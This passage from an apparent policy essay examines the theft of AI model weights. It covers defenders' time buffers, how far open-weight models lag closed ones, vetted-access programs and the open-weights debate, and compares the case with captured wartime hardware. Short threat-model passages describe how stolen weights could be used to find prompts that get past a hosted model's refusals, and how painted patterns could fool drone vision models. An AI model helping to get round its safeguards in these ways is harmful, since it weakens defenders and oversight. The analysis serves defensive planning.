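Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a capability, for example by keeping their best models closed for a while. Researchers can forecast the capability earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had warned that its models were close to being able to do this.

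The strategy works only if someone recognises the danger early, the preparations are possible in the time available, and progress isn't so fast that several new threats arrive at once. It could also fail if a new technique suddenly made models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Toner is not confident that these conditions will hold, and she says the strategy doesn't address AI systems that escape human control.

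Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, point out that a buffer only gives defenders time. Large software companies can use a powerful model immediately, but a hospital or water company may have nobody who can use one. They recommend starting with organisations whose failure would do the most harm, or with security firms and cloud companies that already protect many customers. They also want governments to pay for tools that fit these organisations' systems and for engineers to install them. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals.

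### How far behind open-weight models are

The buffer's length depends partly on how soon someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and on cyber ranges. It then looked for an earlier closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two release dates.

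In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) of Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in general ability, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag was the time since that date, and it averaged four months.

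To decide what counted as "significantly better", they randomly resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. If the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples, they counted it as possibly having caught up. When they replaced this generous rule with one requiring the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months.

| Measured by | Open-weight models | Subject | Lag |
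|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Cyber range | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Cyber range | More than 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best model on each day, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
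| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | General | About 8 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's headline estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones leaves out the open models' worst result. On the cyber range that simulates a company network, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not the best closed model at cyber tasks even then. AISI treats its cyber-range results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so their true lag may be somewhat shorter.

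The two studies differ in method as well as subject. AISI measured the lag on the day an open model came out, when it is shortest. Edwards and Emberson also counted the days between releases, when the lag grows, which should make their average longer than AISI's, but their generous rule for catching up shortens it. The similarity between the figures of four months and 4 to 7 months is therefore partly a coincidence.

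Both studies may be poor guides to the models that a thief would most want. Edwards and Emberson could include only models with enough public results, so they probably understate the lag when companies keep stronger models private. AISI compared the open models with closed ones released before April 2026, and it warns that open developers may take longer to match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. For planning, a lag of four months seems a sensible minimum for cyber, and eight months a reasonable middle estimate for a model that is a large advance.

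### How a theft changes the buffer

A secret theft can end the buffer for the thief while it continues for other attackers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a capability becomes widely available 180 days after it first appears. A thief who copies the model on day 30 and needs 10 days to set it up has the capability on day 40, 140 days before other attackers. If the thief instead publishes the weights on day 30, the buffer ends at about the same time for anyone with suitable machines.

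The theft of an unreleased model can be worse, because the thief may be using it before anyone outside the company knows the capability exists. The owner can help other defenders partly catch up by telling them what its internal tests found.

Defenders should also change their priorities after a secret theft. They normally have to prepare for a broad mix of attackers who will all get the capability later, but after a theft a particular government or criminal group may have it now. It therefore makes sense to protect that group's likely targets first and return to the general work afterwards.

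### Whether a stolen model soon loses its value

Banerjee doubts that weights are worth $100 million, partly on the grounds that buyers can soon download something equally good. This is convincing for an old model. If someone steals a model that has been on sale for eight months, and downloadable models lag by four to seven months, an equally good one is probably already available and likely to be cheap to use. AISI found that, at list prices, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on the same tasks.

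If a model is new when a thief copies it, an open-weight equal arrives too late to help defenders. In the running example, the thief is ready on day 10 and the defenders finish on day 111. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, the open-weight equal would appear between about day 120 and day 210, so the thief would be alone with the capability for the whole 101-day exposure window. Some effects, such as stolen data and hidden access to networks, would last much longer.

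A stolen model loses its value to the thief when many other people can do the same things, so defenders are no safer at that point. The patches and other defences they built after the theft will still be useful, which is one reason to start on them even if nobody has seen an attack.

An unreleased model that speeds up AI research is an important exception. The thief can use it to build better models, and keeps those models after the stolen one is out of date. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the model makes research 50% faster and that a rival laboratory steals it six months before an equally good model becomes public. In those six months the rival makes nine months of progress, and nobody can take back the extra three. The owner has the same model and probably more chips, so the rival won't necessarily overtake it, but the theft prevents the owner from pulling three months further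 ahead.

Toner limits her argument to fixed capabilities, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. It doesn't apply to a contest over who has the best model, because the ability needed to lead keeps rising. Training a frontier model still takes very many advanced chips, so she considers export controls more realistic in that contest than for stopping terrorists. If a rival in the contest steals a model, limiting its supply of chips might achieve more than giving defenders the model, since no software patch can undo the rival's gain in research speed.

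### Vetted access and fewer refusals

Developers can give access to a short list of partners, as Anthropic did with Glasswing, or let anyone apply and vet the applicants. OpenAI chose graduated access for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for security work, according to Ee and Kraprayoon. A short list is quicker to set up and easier to monitor, but it favours organisations the developer already knows. Every additional user adds some risk, as Anthropic learned when someone working for a contractor shared access to Mythos.

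Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. In August 2026 it opened the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 to more defenders and set aside $35 million of credits, partly to help open-source developers fix flaws, as ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports. In October it introduced three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes them in detail:

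- **Defense Access** covers incident response, the analysis of malicious software and similar work. Organisations and individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- **Red Team Access** lets organisations carry out authorised attacks on systems and develop exploits. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
- **Specialized Access** is for testing critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews applications with the US government and sets no target time.

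Defense Access addresses the refusals that Hugging Face's responders met when they asked hosted models to examine attack commands. But that intrusion lasted less than five days, so a two-day wait for access is long, and organisations should apply before they need it. Anthropic warns that approved users may still meet some refusals, and it normally requires them to let it retain their data, which could deter a company whose logs contain stolen passwords.

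An open-weight model run locally, like the one Hugging Face's responders switched to, avoids these problems, and no company can withdraw it during an emergency. However, responders need enough hardware and skilled people to run it, and it may be months behind the thief's model. It therefore makes sense for an organisation to use a hosted model for the hardest work and keep a tested local one in reserve.

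The owner of a stolen model can give defenders access more freely, because refusing a carefully vetted hospital or software maker doesn't keep the model from the thief. The owner still has good reason to vet applicants, since other attackers don't have the model.

### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They argued that when attackers use advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities", as quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The companies accepted that open weights carry risks, but said openness also lets more people find and fix flaws.

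The limits of vetted access are the best evidence for their case. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had reached only about 200 organisations by June. No developer can vet everyone who needs help quickly enough in an emergency, and those it misses are likely to be small, poor or foreign. A thief with a stolen model faces no such checks, and a ban on open weights would mainly restrict people who obey the law.

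Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied days later that open weights seemed at least as likely to hinder the development of safeguards as to help it. The strongest objection is that publishing weights gives a capability to every attacker on the same day, while defenders can fix flaws only as fast as people can write and install patches. Projects had patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by November. A developer can release a closed model later but can never recall published weights. A biological attack could also do irreparable harm before any defence was ready.

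Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips for running open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. On the evidence so far, the signatories are more convincing about models whose abilities have been widely available for some time, because attackers gain little from one more copy. Amodei is more convincing about a model like Mythos Preview at its launch, when even the largest software companies had only begun using it to look for flaws.

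A theft can change whether the owner should release a particular model. After a public leak, attackers already have the weights, so withholding the model mainly hurts defenders who won't use stolen files. After a secret theft, publishing the weights would help defenders everywhere but would also give every other attacker the access that only the thief has.

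## How captured weapons and equipment compare

Armed forces were capturing each other's equipment long before anyone could steal an AI model, and historians can date many of the steps that followed. An army that captures a weapon has to work out how an unfamiliar system behaves, much as an outside tester does with someone else's model. The army that lost the weapon already knows how it works but has to deal with an enemy that now knows too, as does the owner of stolen weights. Most captures put one side in each position, so a single case can provide evidence about both.

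### The magnetic mine, 1939

In November 1939 Germany was laying magnetic mines off the east coast of England. The mines lay on the seabed until a passing steel ship disturbed the Earth's magnetic field enough to set them off.

On the evening of 22 November, a German aircraft dropped a magnetic mine in shallow water off Shoeburyness, in the Thames estuary. (The Australian War Memorial gives the date as 23 November.) The National Library of New Zealand's *"De-gaussing" Ships in New Zealand* reports that soldiers fired a few shots at the mine, without effect, before they told the Admiralty. Someone photographed it by flashlight at 2.30 in the morning, and naval experts under Lieutenant-Commander John Ouvry arrived two hours later. According to *Fighting the Secret Weapons*, they had orders to recover it at all costs, and many ships were anchored in the river, unable to sail until the channel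 was clear. The team made the mine safe that day. The physicist Albert B. Wood and two assistants then took its fuse apart at Portsmouth.

The British learned from the fuse the details they needed for a countermeasure called degaussing, which runs an electric current through cables around a ship's hull to cancel most of the ship's magnetic field. Suppose, in invented units, that a ship changes the field at the seabed by 100 and that a change of 50 sets off the mine. If the cables produce a change of −80, the net change is 20, which is too small to set off the mine.

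By April 1940, less than five months after the mine was recovered, a press report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past described "remarkably simple equipment" that made ships as safe from the mines as wooden ones. In August, about nine months after the recovery, ships as far away as New Zealand were getting the treatment. Examining the mine had taken days, but protecting ships took much longer because each one needed its own cables or treatment.

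Britain could move this quickly partly because it had started working on magnetic mines before the war. The Engineer's *November 1945* quotes an account of this work, which included studies of ships' magnetism that laid the groundwork for degaussing. Britain had also brought its own magnetic mine into service in 1939, according to trenchart.us' *How Britain Beat Germany’s Magnetic Sea Mines*. People who already understood the subject could therefore learn from the captured mine which version of the problem they faced. Defenders who have used and attacked similar models for years would have the same advantage with a stolen one.

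The British were also lucky that degaussing worked against every mine with that type of fuse, and that a mine already on the seabed couldn't switch to a different type. A general AI model that fails to exploit one flaw can look for another.

### The B-29 and its Soviet copy, 1944 to 1949

The B-29 was the most advanced American bomber of the Second World War. The Soviet Union asked for it three times under Lend-Lease, the programme that supplied American equipment to allies, and Washington refused each time. On 29 July 1944, a B-29 with electrical trouble landed at Vladivostok after a raid on Manchuria. The Soviet Union didn't want to provoke Japan, with which it was not yet at war, so it kept the aircraft. Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R.* describes what happened to this bomber and to two more that landed later that year. A fourth crashed nearby, according to Air & Space Forces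 Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber*.

A small team of Soviet pilots and technicians studied the first aircraft using an English dictionary and the manuals on board, and relabelled every switch. They flew it on 9 January 1945, a little over five months after it landed. The decision to copy it came only on 22 June. The designer Andrei Tupolev then had his staff take one bomber apart, keep a second as a reference and leave the third flying.

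Soviet engineers copying the B-29 measured and photographed some 105,000 parts, and about a thousand draftsmen produced 40,000 detailed drawings. More than 900 factories and institutes took part, but they could not copy everything. The B-29's aluminium skin was a sixteenth of an inch thick, and Soviet plants, which worked in metric units, couldn't make sheets of exactly that thickness. Tupolev used sheets of between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres instead, and the finished bomber weighed only 1% more than the original. Soviet industry couldn't make the large tyres either, so agents bought some on the war-surplus market in the West. The engines were a Soviet design, though Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* notes that their cylinders resembled those of an American engine that the Soviet Union had built under licence.

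The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, nearly three years after the first B-29 landed at Vladivostok. It became truly operational in 1948 and 1949, and the fleet eventually reached 845 aircraft.

The United States knew from the start that it had lost the B-29 bombers, but public evidence that the Soviet Union had copied them took about three years to appear. At an air show near Moscow in August 1947, Western observers saw three bombers and assumed they were the missing B-29s. Then a passenger version flew past, and a fourth aircraft meant that Soviet factories were building the type, although this one contained parts from the dismantled B-29.

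The Tu-4 could have reached New York or Chicago only on a one-way flight, but it and its jet-powered successors prompted the United States to build new air defences in the 1950s, including Nike anti-aircraft missiles and radar-guided guns. Ingenium's title describes the cost to North American taxpayers as "a fantastic sum of money". The original owner's main expense was defending against the copies, and the same would be true after a theft of model weights.

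Smithsonian magazine also credits the project to copy the B-29 with modernising the Soviet aviation industry. Hundreds of factories had to learn to use new materials and methods, which they could use again on the next aircraft. A thief learns no comparable skills by copying a file of model weights.

### The Sidewinder and the K-13, 1958 to 1960

The Sidewinder is an American missile that steers towards the heat of an aircraft's engine. In 1958, when Communist China and Taiwan were fighting over islands in the Taiwan Strait, Chinese MiG-17 fighters could fly higher and faster than Taiwan's American-built jets. The War Zone's *The Legendary Sidewinder Missile Made Its First Kill Over The Taiwan Strait* reports that the United States rushed Sidewinders to Taiwan in response.

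MiGFlug's *How a Dud Sidewinder Armed the Soviets* dates the Sidewinder's first successful use to 24 September 1958. Young's *Freedom's Flying Snake* begins its account of the fighting with a formation of 20 MiG-17s on 22 September. According to MiGFlug, a Sidewinder lodged in a MiG-17 on 28 September without exploding, and the Chinese recovered it intact. The Soviet Union copied it as the K-13, which was in service by 1960. If the K-13 entered service that year, the copy took 15 to 27 months.

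How the Soviet Union got the design is less certain. MiGFlug is a commercial site that sells flights in military jets, and Smithsonian magazine's *Sidewinder* says instead that Soviet designers worked from stolen plans and copied the missile so closely that it had the same part numbers. The part numbers don't show which account is right, since a captured missile may also have had numbers on its parts. Soviet designers may well have had both the missile and the plans. In that case, the missile would have shown them how their copy should behave, and the plans would have saved them much of the measuring that Tupolev's staff had to do. A thief who takes a model's code along with its weights saves time in a similar way.

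The Sidewinder missile is a better comparison than the bomber for a small AI model. It was cheap enough to produce in very large numbers. The Soviet Union exported its copy, the K-13, throughout the Warsaw Pact, and China later copied the K-13. By then, the United States could not stop the design from spreading, and it stayed ahead by improving the Sidewinder.

### The MiG-25, 1976 to 1983

On 6 September 1976 Viktor Belenko, a Soviet lieutenant, flew his MiG-25 to Hakodate in northern Japan and asked for asylum in the United States. Western analysts knew the aircraft, the fastest Soviet fighter, mainly from photographs. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Japan* (1976), a folder of declassified papers, includes the first report on it by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency.

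Japanese forces examined the aircraft first. An 11-man American team began work on 19 September and was still at Hakodate on 21 September, the last day that the report covers. The agency issued the report on 24 September, 18 days after the landing. It listed the materials, described the engines and antennas, and compared what Belenko said with earlier American estimates:

| Maximum speed | American estimate | Belenko's figure |
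|---|---|---|
| High altitude, with missiles | Mach 2.80 | Mach 2.83 |
| High altitude, without missiles | Mach 3.0 | Mach 3.0 |
| Sea level | 540 knots | 640 knots |

The estimates of the aircraft's speed at high altitude were very good, but the estimate for sea level was 100 knots too low. The report suggests that the analysts had not known how much of the aircraft's skin was steel, which allows higher speeds in dense air. The radar used old-fashioned vacuum tubes, and the examiners found no sign that it could pick out low-flying aircraft against the ground. The report warned that its information was fragmentary and that firm judgements would be premature.

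Politics then determined the timetable. Japan wanted the Americans' direct access to end when its foreign minister met his Soviet counterpart in New York at the end of September. Washington objected that its experts had had the aircraft for barely a week and needed at least several more days. According to another of the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Japan* (1976) folders, the examination was still going on around the clock on 30 September, and the experts would not meet some of their aims because these would have required detailed laboratory work.

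*Bonanza or Bust*, a magazine article from November 1976, describes a three-week American study and reports that the feared aircraft was a crude, early version. The intelligence report had judged it less than a year old and typical of the newest production. Both could be right, since a factory can keep building an old design, but analysts still had to work out how much this version revealed about the others, as the owner of a stolen checkpoint must. The National Interest's *Russia's MiG-25 Foxbat Was the Ultimate Flying Paper Tiger* puts the inspection at 60 days, which probably includes days when nobody was examining the aircraft. Japan then shipped it back in pieces. The Soviet Union billed Japan $10 million for the damage and received a bill for $40,000 in return.

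The Soviet Union was in the position of an AI company whose weights had been stolen, and its response took years. It knew of the loss almost immediately and needed no time to study its own aircraft, so D and C were close to zero. According to testpilot.ru's *MiG-25PD (product 84D) «FoxBat-E»*, the government ordered an improved version with better resistance to jamming. To save time, the engineers adapted the radar of another fighter, the MiG-23ML, instead of designing one from scratch, as *Sapfir Radar* explains. But the aircraft also needed modified engines, with generators to supply the new radar's electricity.

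The improved MiG-25 first flew on 19 November 1977, more than 14 months after Belenko's defection. Official tests ended in February 1979, and the aircraft entered service in 1979 or 1980. Repair plants finished converting the older interceptors in 1983, about seven years after the defection.

Simha (2016), in *How a Soviet pilot's defection to Japan benefitted MiG*, argues that the loss helped the MiG-25 sell abroad. Export versions of the improved aircraft, for customers such as Iraq, Syria and Algeria, had an older Smerch-type radar. The Americans already knew that radar's secrets, so the Soviet Union had less to lose by selling it. A developer might likewise reason that it has less to lose by publishing a model that has already leaked.

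### The intervals side by side

| Case | Examination | Countermeasure ready | Roll-out | Copies in the other side's service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mine | Days | Less than 5 months | Still under way after 9 months | None needed; Britain had its own |
| B-29 | 5 months to the first Soviet test flight; parts measured from July 1945 | New American air defences in the 1950s | 1950s | 1948–49, or roughly 4 to 5 years |
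| Sidewinder | Not clear | Improved versions, over many years | Gradual | About 15 to 27 months |
| MiG-25 | First report after 18 days | 14 months to first flight; about 3 years to service | About 7 years | None known |

The dates for countermeasures are the weakest part of the comparison, because the Nike missiles were not solely a response to the Tu-4, nor were the improved Sidewinders solely a response to the K-13. The four cases are also famous, and famous captures may have had faster or more dramatic results than ordinary ones.

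### Weights and hardware point by point

| Point of comparison | Captured hardware | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copies for testing | Three B-29s; one MiG-25 | As many as the available chips can run |
| Repeating a test | Uses up parts, fuel and sometimes the specimen | Every run starts from identical weights |
| Producing more | Factories, materials and skilled workers | Copying a file, then finding chips |
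| Modification | One change often forces others | Further training, sometimes in hours |
| Signs of deployment | Test flights, airfields, parades | Possibly none |
| Wear | Constant | None in the weights; chips eventually fail |
| Recall | Possible for the specimen, not for the knowledge | Impossible to verify |
| Changing what the owner has in service | Years of refitting | Days or weeks for a hosted model, with no effect on the copy |

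Tupolev had only three B-29s, so he had to ration them. If his staff broke a part while dismantling one, they had only two others to examine. The Americans in Japan had one aircraft, a limited number of experts and a host government that wanted them to finish. Testers with a model's weights can give every team its own copy, let one team retrain the model while another uses it to attack a simulated network, and return to the original whenever an experiment goes wrong. They can also save a run's random settings and try to reproduce it, which is harder with a test flight because the weather is never quite the same.

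Stalin demanded an exact copy of the B-29 because he understood that changing one part would force changes to others. This happened with the MiG-25, when a radar needed new generators. Fine-tuning a model can also have unwanted effects, such as making it worse at other tasks, but the thief can discover this in an afternoon of testing and go back to the earlier version.

A bomber is hard to hide because it has to fly. Foreign observers learned that the Soviet Union was producing copies when they counted a fourth aircraft. A data centre is large and uses a lot of electricity, but an outside observer can't tell whether its chips are running a stolen model or doing other work.

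Recovering captured hardware helps its owner a little more than it first appears. The Americans kept what they had learned from the MiG-25, but returning it stopped them from running more tests while they still had unanswered questions. According to the State Department's cables, Western countries had thoroughly examined other stray Soviet and East European aircraft before returning them, some without many of their components. An owner who got an aircraft back could at least see what was missing. If a thief returned a disk of stolen weights, the owner could never be sure that no other copy existed.

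Wear on captured equipment matters more over the long run. The first B-29 to land at Vladivostok flew for nearly a decade, but it became increasingly hard to maintain and was scrapped in 1954. Stolen weights will work as well in ten years as they do today, though they may be worth much less by then.

The last row of the table needs a qualification. The Soviet Union changed its MiG-25s because the Americans could now find ways to defeat them. Stealing a model creates a similar risk for the hosted version, because the thief can use the weights to find prompts that get past its refusals and then try those prompts on the owner's service. The owner can retrain the hosted model and switch every customer to the new version at once, while some Soviet squadrons had to wait until 1983 for the changes.

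### What software saves and what it costs

The case that software removes the years a thief once needed to manufacture copies is much stronger than the case that it shortens examination from months to days.

Examination of captured hardware could be fast too. The British had a mine's fuse on the workbench within days. The American report on the MiG-25 came five days after the team began hands-on work, and official testers' quickest assessments of new AI models took about a week. When work on captured hardware took months, the time went to permission, transport, laboratory analysis and, for the B-29, measurements exact enough to manufacture from. Testers of an AI model avoid many of these delays, but the time to a first useful result may be similar.

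Hardware is easier to examine than a model in one respect, because inspection can reveal its fixed limits. An expert can look inside a radar and find that it cannot separate low-flying aircraft from the ground, whoever the pilot is. The Soviet Union could remove that limit only by installing a different radar. Nobody can yet read a comparable limit from a model's weights. Tests show only what the model has done so far, and a thief may get it to do more. Defenders can therefore start examining a model quickly and still not reach a definite end.

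Copying an AI model takes far less time and effort than manufacturing a copy of a captured weapon. At one gigabyte per second, copying the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3's files takes about 26 minutes. The Soviet Union needed more than 900 factories and institutes and nearly three years to build and fly its first copy of the B-29.

In the running example, the thief of a model is ready on day 10 and the defenders finish on day 111. If the thief had instead needed as long as the Soviet Union took to bring the Tu-4 into service, from July 1944 to 1948 at the earliest, A in the formula would be about 1,250 days, and the defenders would finish more than 1,100 days early. Even if they had learned of the theft only at the air show, about 1,100 days after the first landing, and then taken the example's 81 days for the rest of the work, they would have finished roughly 70 days before 1948 began.

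The United States did not have that much time to spare, because real air defences take far longer than 81 days to build. But the comparison shows how much protection slow manufacture used to give. Removing a three- or four-year delay for the thief matters more than any time the defender could save through better testing.

Stolen hacking tools such as EternalBlue fall between captured weapons and stolen AI models. Copying them doesn't require a factory, but a single patch can remove the flaw that a tool exploits, much as degaussing ships countered mines with magnetic fuses.

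### Where the thief still has to wait

The main exception is chips, which are physical products made in a small number of factories. A thief who has the weights but no suitable computers is in a similar position to the Soviet designers before they had the right tyres. A chip shortage is not a severe obstacle to running a model the size of Kimi K3, because 32 rented chips are enough. It is more serious for a larger model, or for a government that cannot buy or rent many advanced chips.

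The number of chips a thief needs also depends on how much they want to do at once. Running 845 separate installations of Kimi K3, one for each Tu-4, would take 27,040 chips and cost about $1.3 million a day at $2 per chip-hour. This overstates the difficulty, since one installation can work on many tasks at the same time, but it shows that running more copies of a model costs money even when copying the weights is free. A thief who wants to break into one company can start with a single installation, while a government that wants thousands of artificial researchers has to find or build data centres for them, which may take years if it has none to spare.

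Harms that depend on laboratories or materials have a different delay. A model can explain how to grow a pathogen, but somebody still has to obtain it, keep it alive and repeat the steps that fail. That work counts towards A in the formula. Suppose, with invented figures, that the stolen model runs on day 10 and the laboratory work takes another 200 days. The thief is then ready on day 210, so defences in place by day 111 are ready in time.

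That is less reassuring than it looks, because the 111 days come from an example about software, and biological defences can take much longer to prepare. The thief may also have lacked only what it stole. If it already had a laboratory and trained staff, it would avoid most of the 200-day delay. Defenders can therefore rely on the delay only if they know something about the thief, such as whether it has a laboratory.

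The years needed to manufacture copies also never protected anyone from the captured original. The Soviet Union could fly its first B-29 after five months, long before it had built a copy. One bomber could pose little threat to the United States, but one running model might be enough for a serious attack on a computer network.

### Models built into machines

Some models run inside a vehicle or weapon, such as a drone that uses one to recognise what its camera sees. An enemy that captures the machine also gets the model's weights if it can read them from memory. Encryption may prevent or slow this. Capture itself is hard to prevent, because a weapon in use is likely to end up in enemy territory. According to MiGFlug's dates, China had an unexploded Sidewinder four days after the missile's first success.

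The enemy can then test the model much faster than the airframe. It can copy the weights and run millions of images through the model, on as many chips as the enemy has, to find out which ones cause errors. But it has only one airframe for testing speed, range and radio equipment, and a hard landing could end those tests. The image results may be misleading, because the real camera vibrates, gets dirty and has to work in fog.

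What the enemy learns from one captured drone applies to every drone with the same weights, just as one mine at Shoeburyness revealed how the fuse worked in all the others like it. If a painted pattern makes the model classify a lorry as a shed, it will do so on every drone in the fleet. The Soviet Union faced the same risk with its radar in 1976.

The owner's response depends on which part is at fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that the enemy has found both the painted pattern and a type of smoke that the camera can't see through. The owner could add examples of the pattern to the training data, retrain the model in 14 days and send the new weights to the fleet in another 3. Retraining wouldn't solve the smoke problem. That would take another sensor, which might also require more electrical power, a different mounting and new flight tests. If that work went at the pace of the MiG-25's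 new radar, the first modified drone would fly after 14 months and the last would be ready after seven years.

Sending new weights also has limits. They have to fit the chip already in the drone and run fast enough on it, so the owner cannot simply install a larger model. Drones in storage or out of radio contact will keep the old version until somebody reaches them. The owner also has to test the update, because a change that stops the painted pattern from fooling the model could make it worse at recognising something else. A company that hosts a chatbot can withdraw a bad update within minutes, but a drone with a bad update may fire on the wrong target before the owner can withdraw it.

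The weights alone may be less useful to an enemy than those of a general model. A network that steers one type of drone is of little use without a similar camera, airframe and control system. An enemy that wants its own fleet has to manufacture these, so it would face some of the delay that the Soviet Union had in copying the B-29. If it already builds similar drones, it may only have to adapt the model to its own sensors, which could be quick. The weights might be most useful to an enemy with no drones at all, which could use them to work out how to hide from its opponent's drones.
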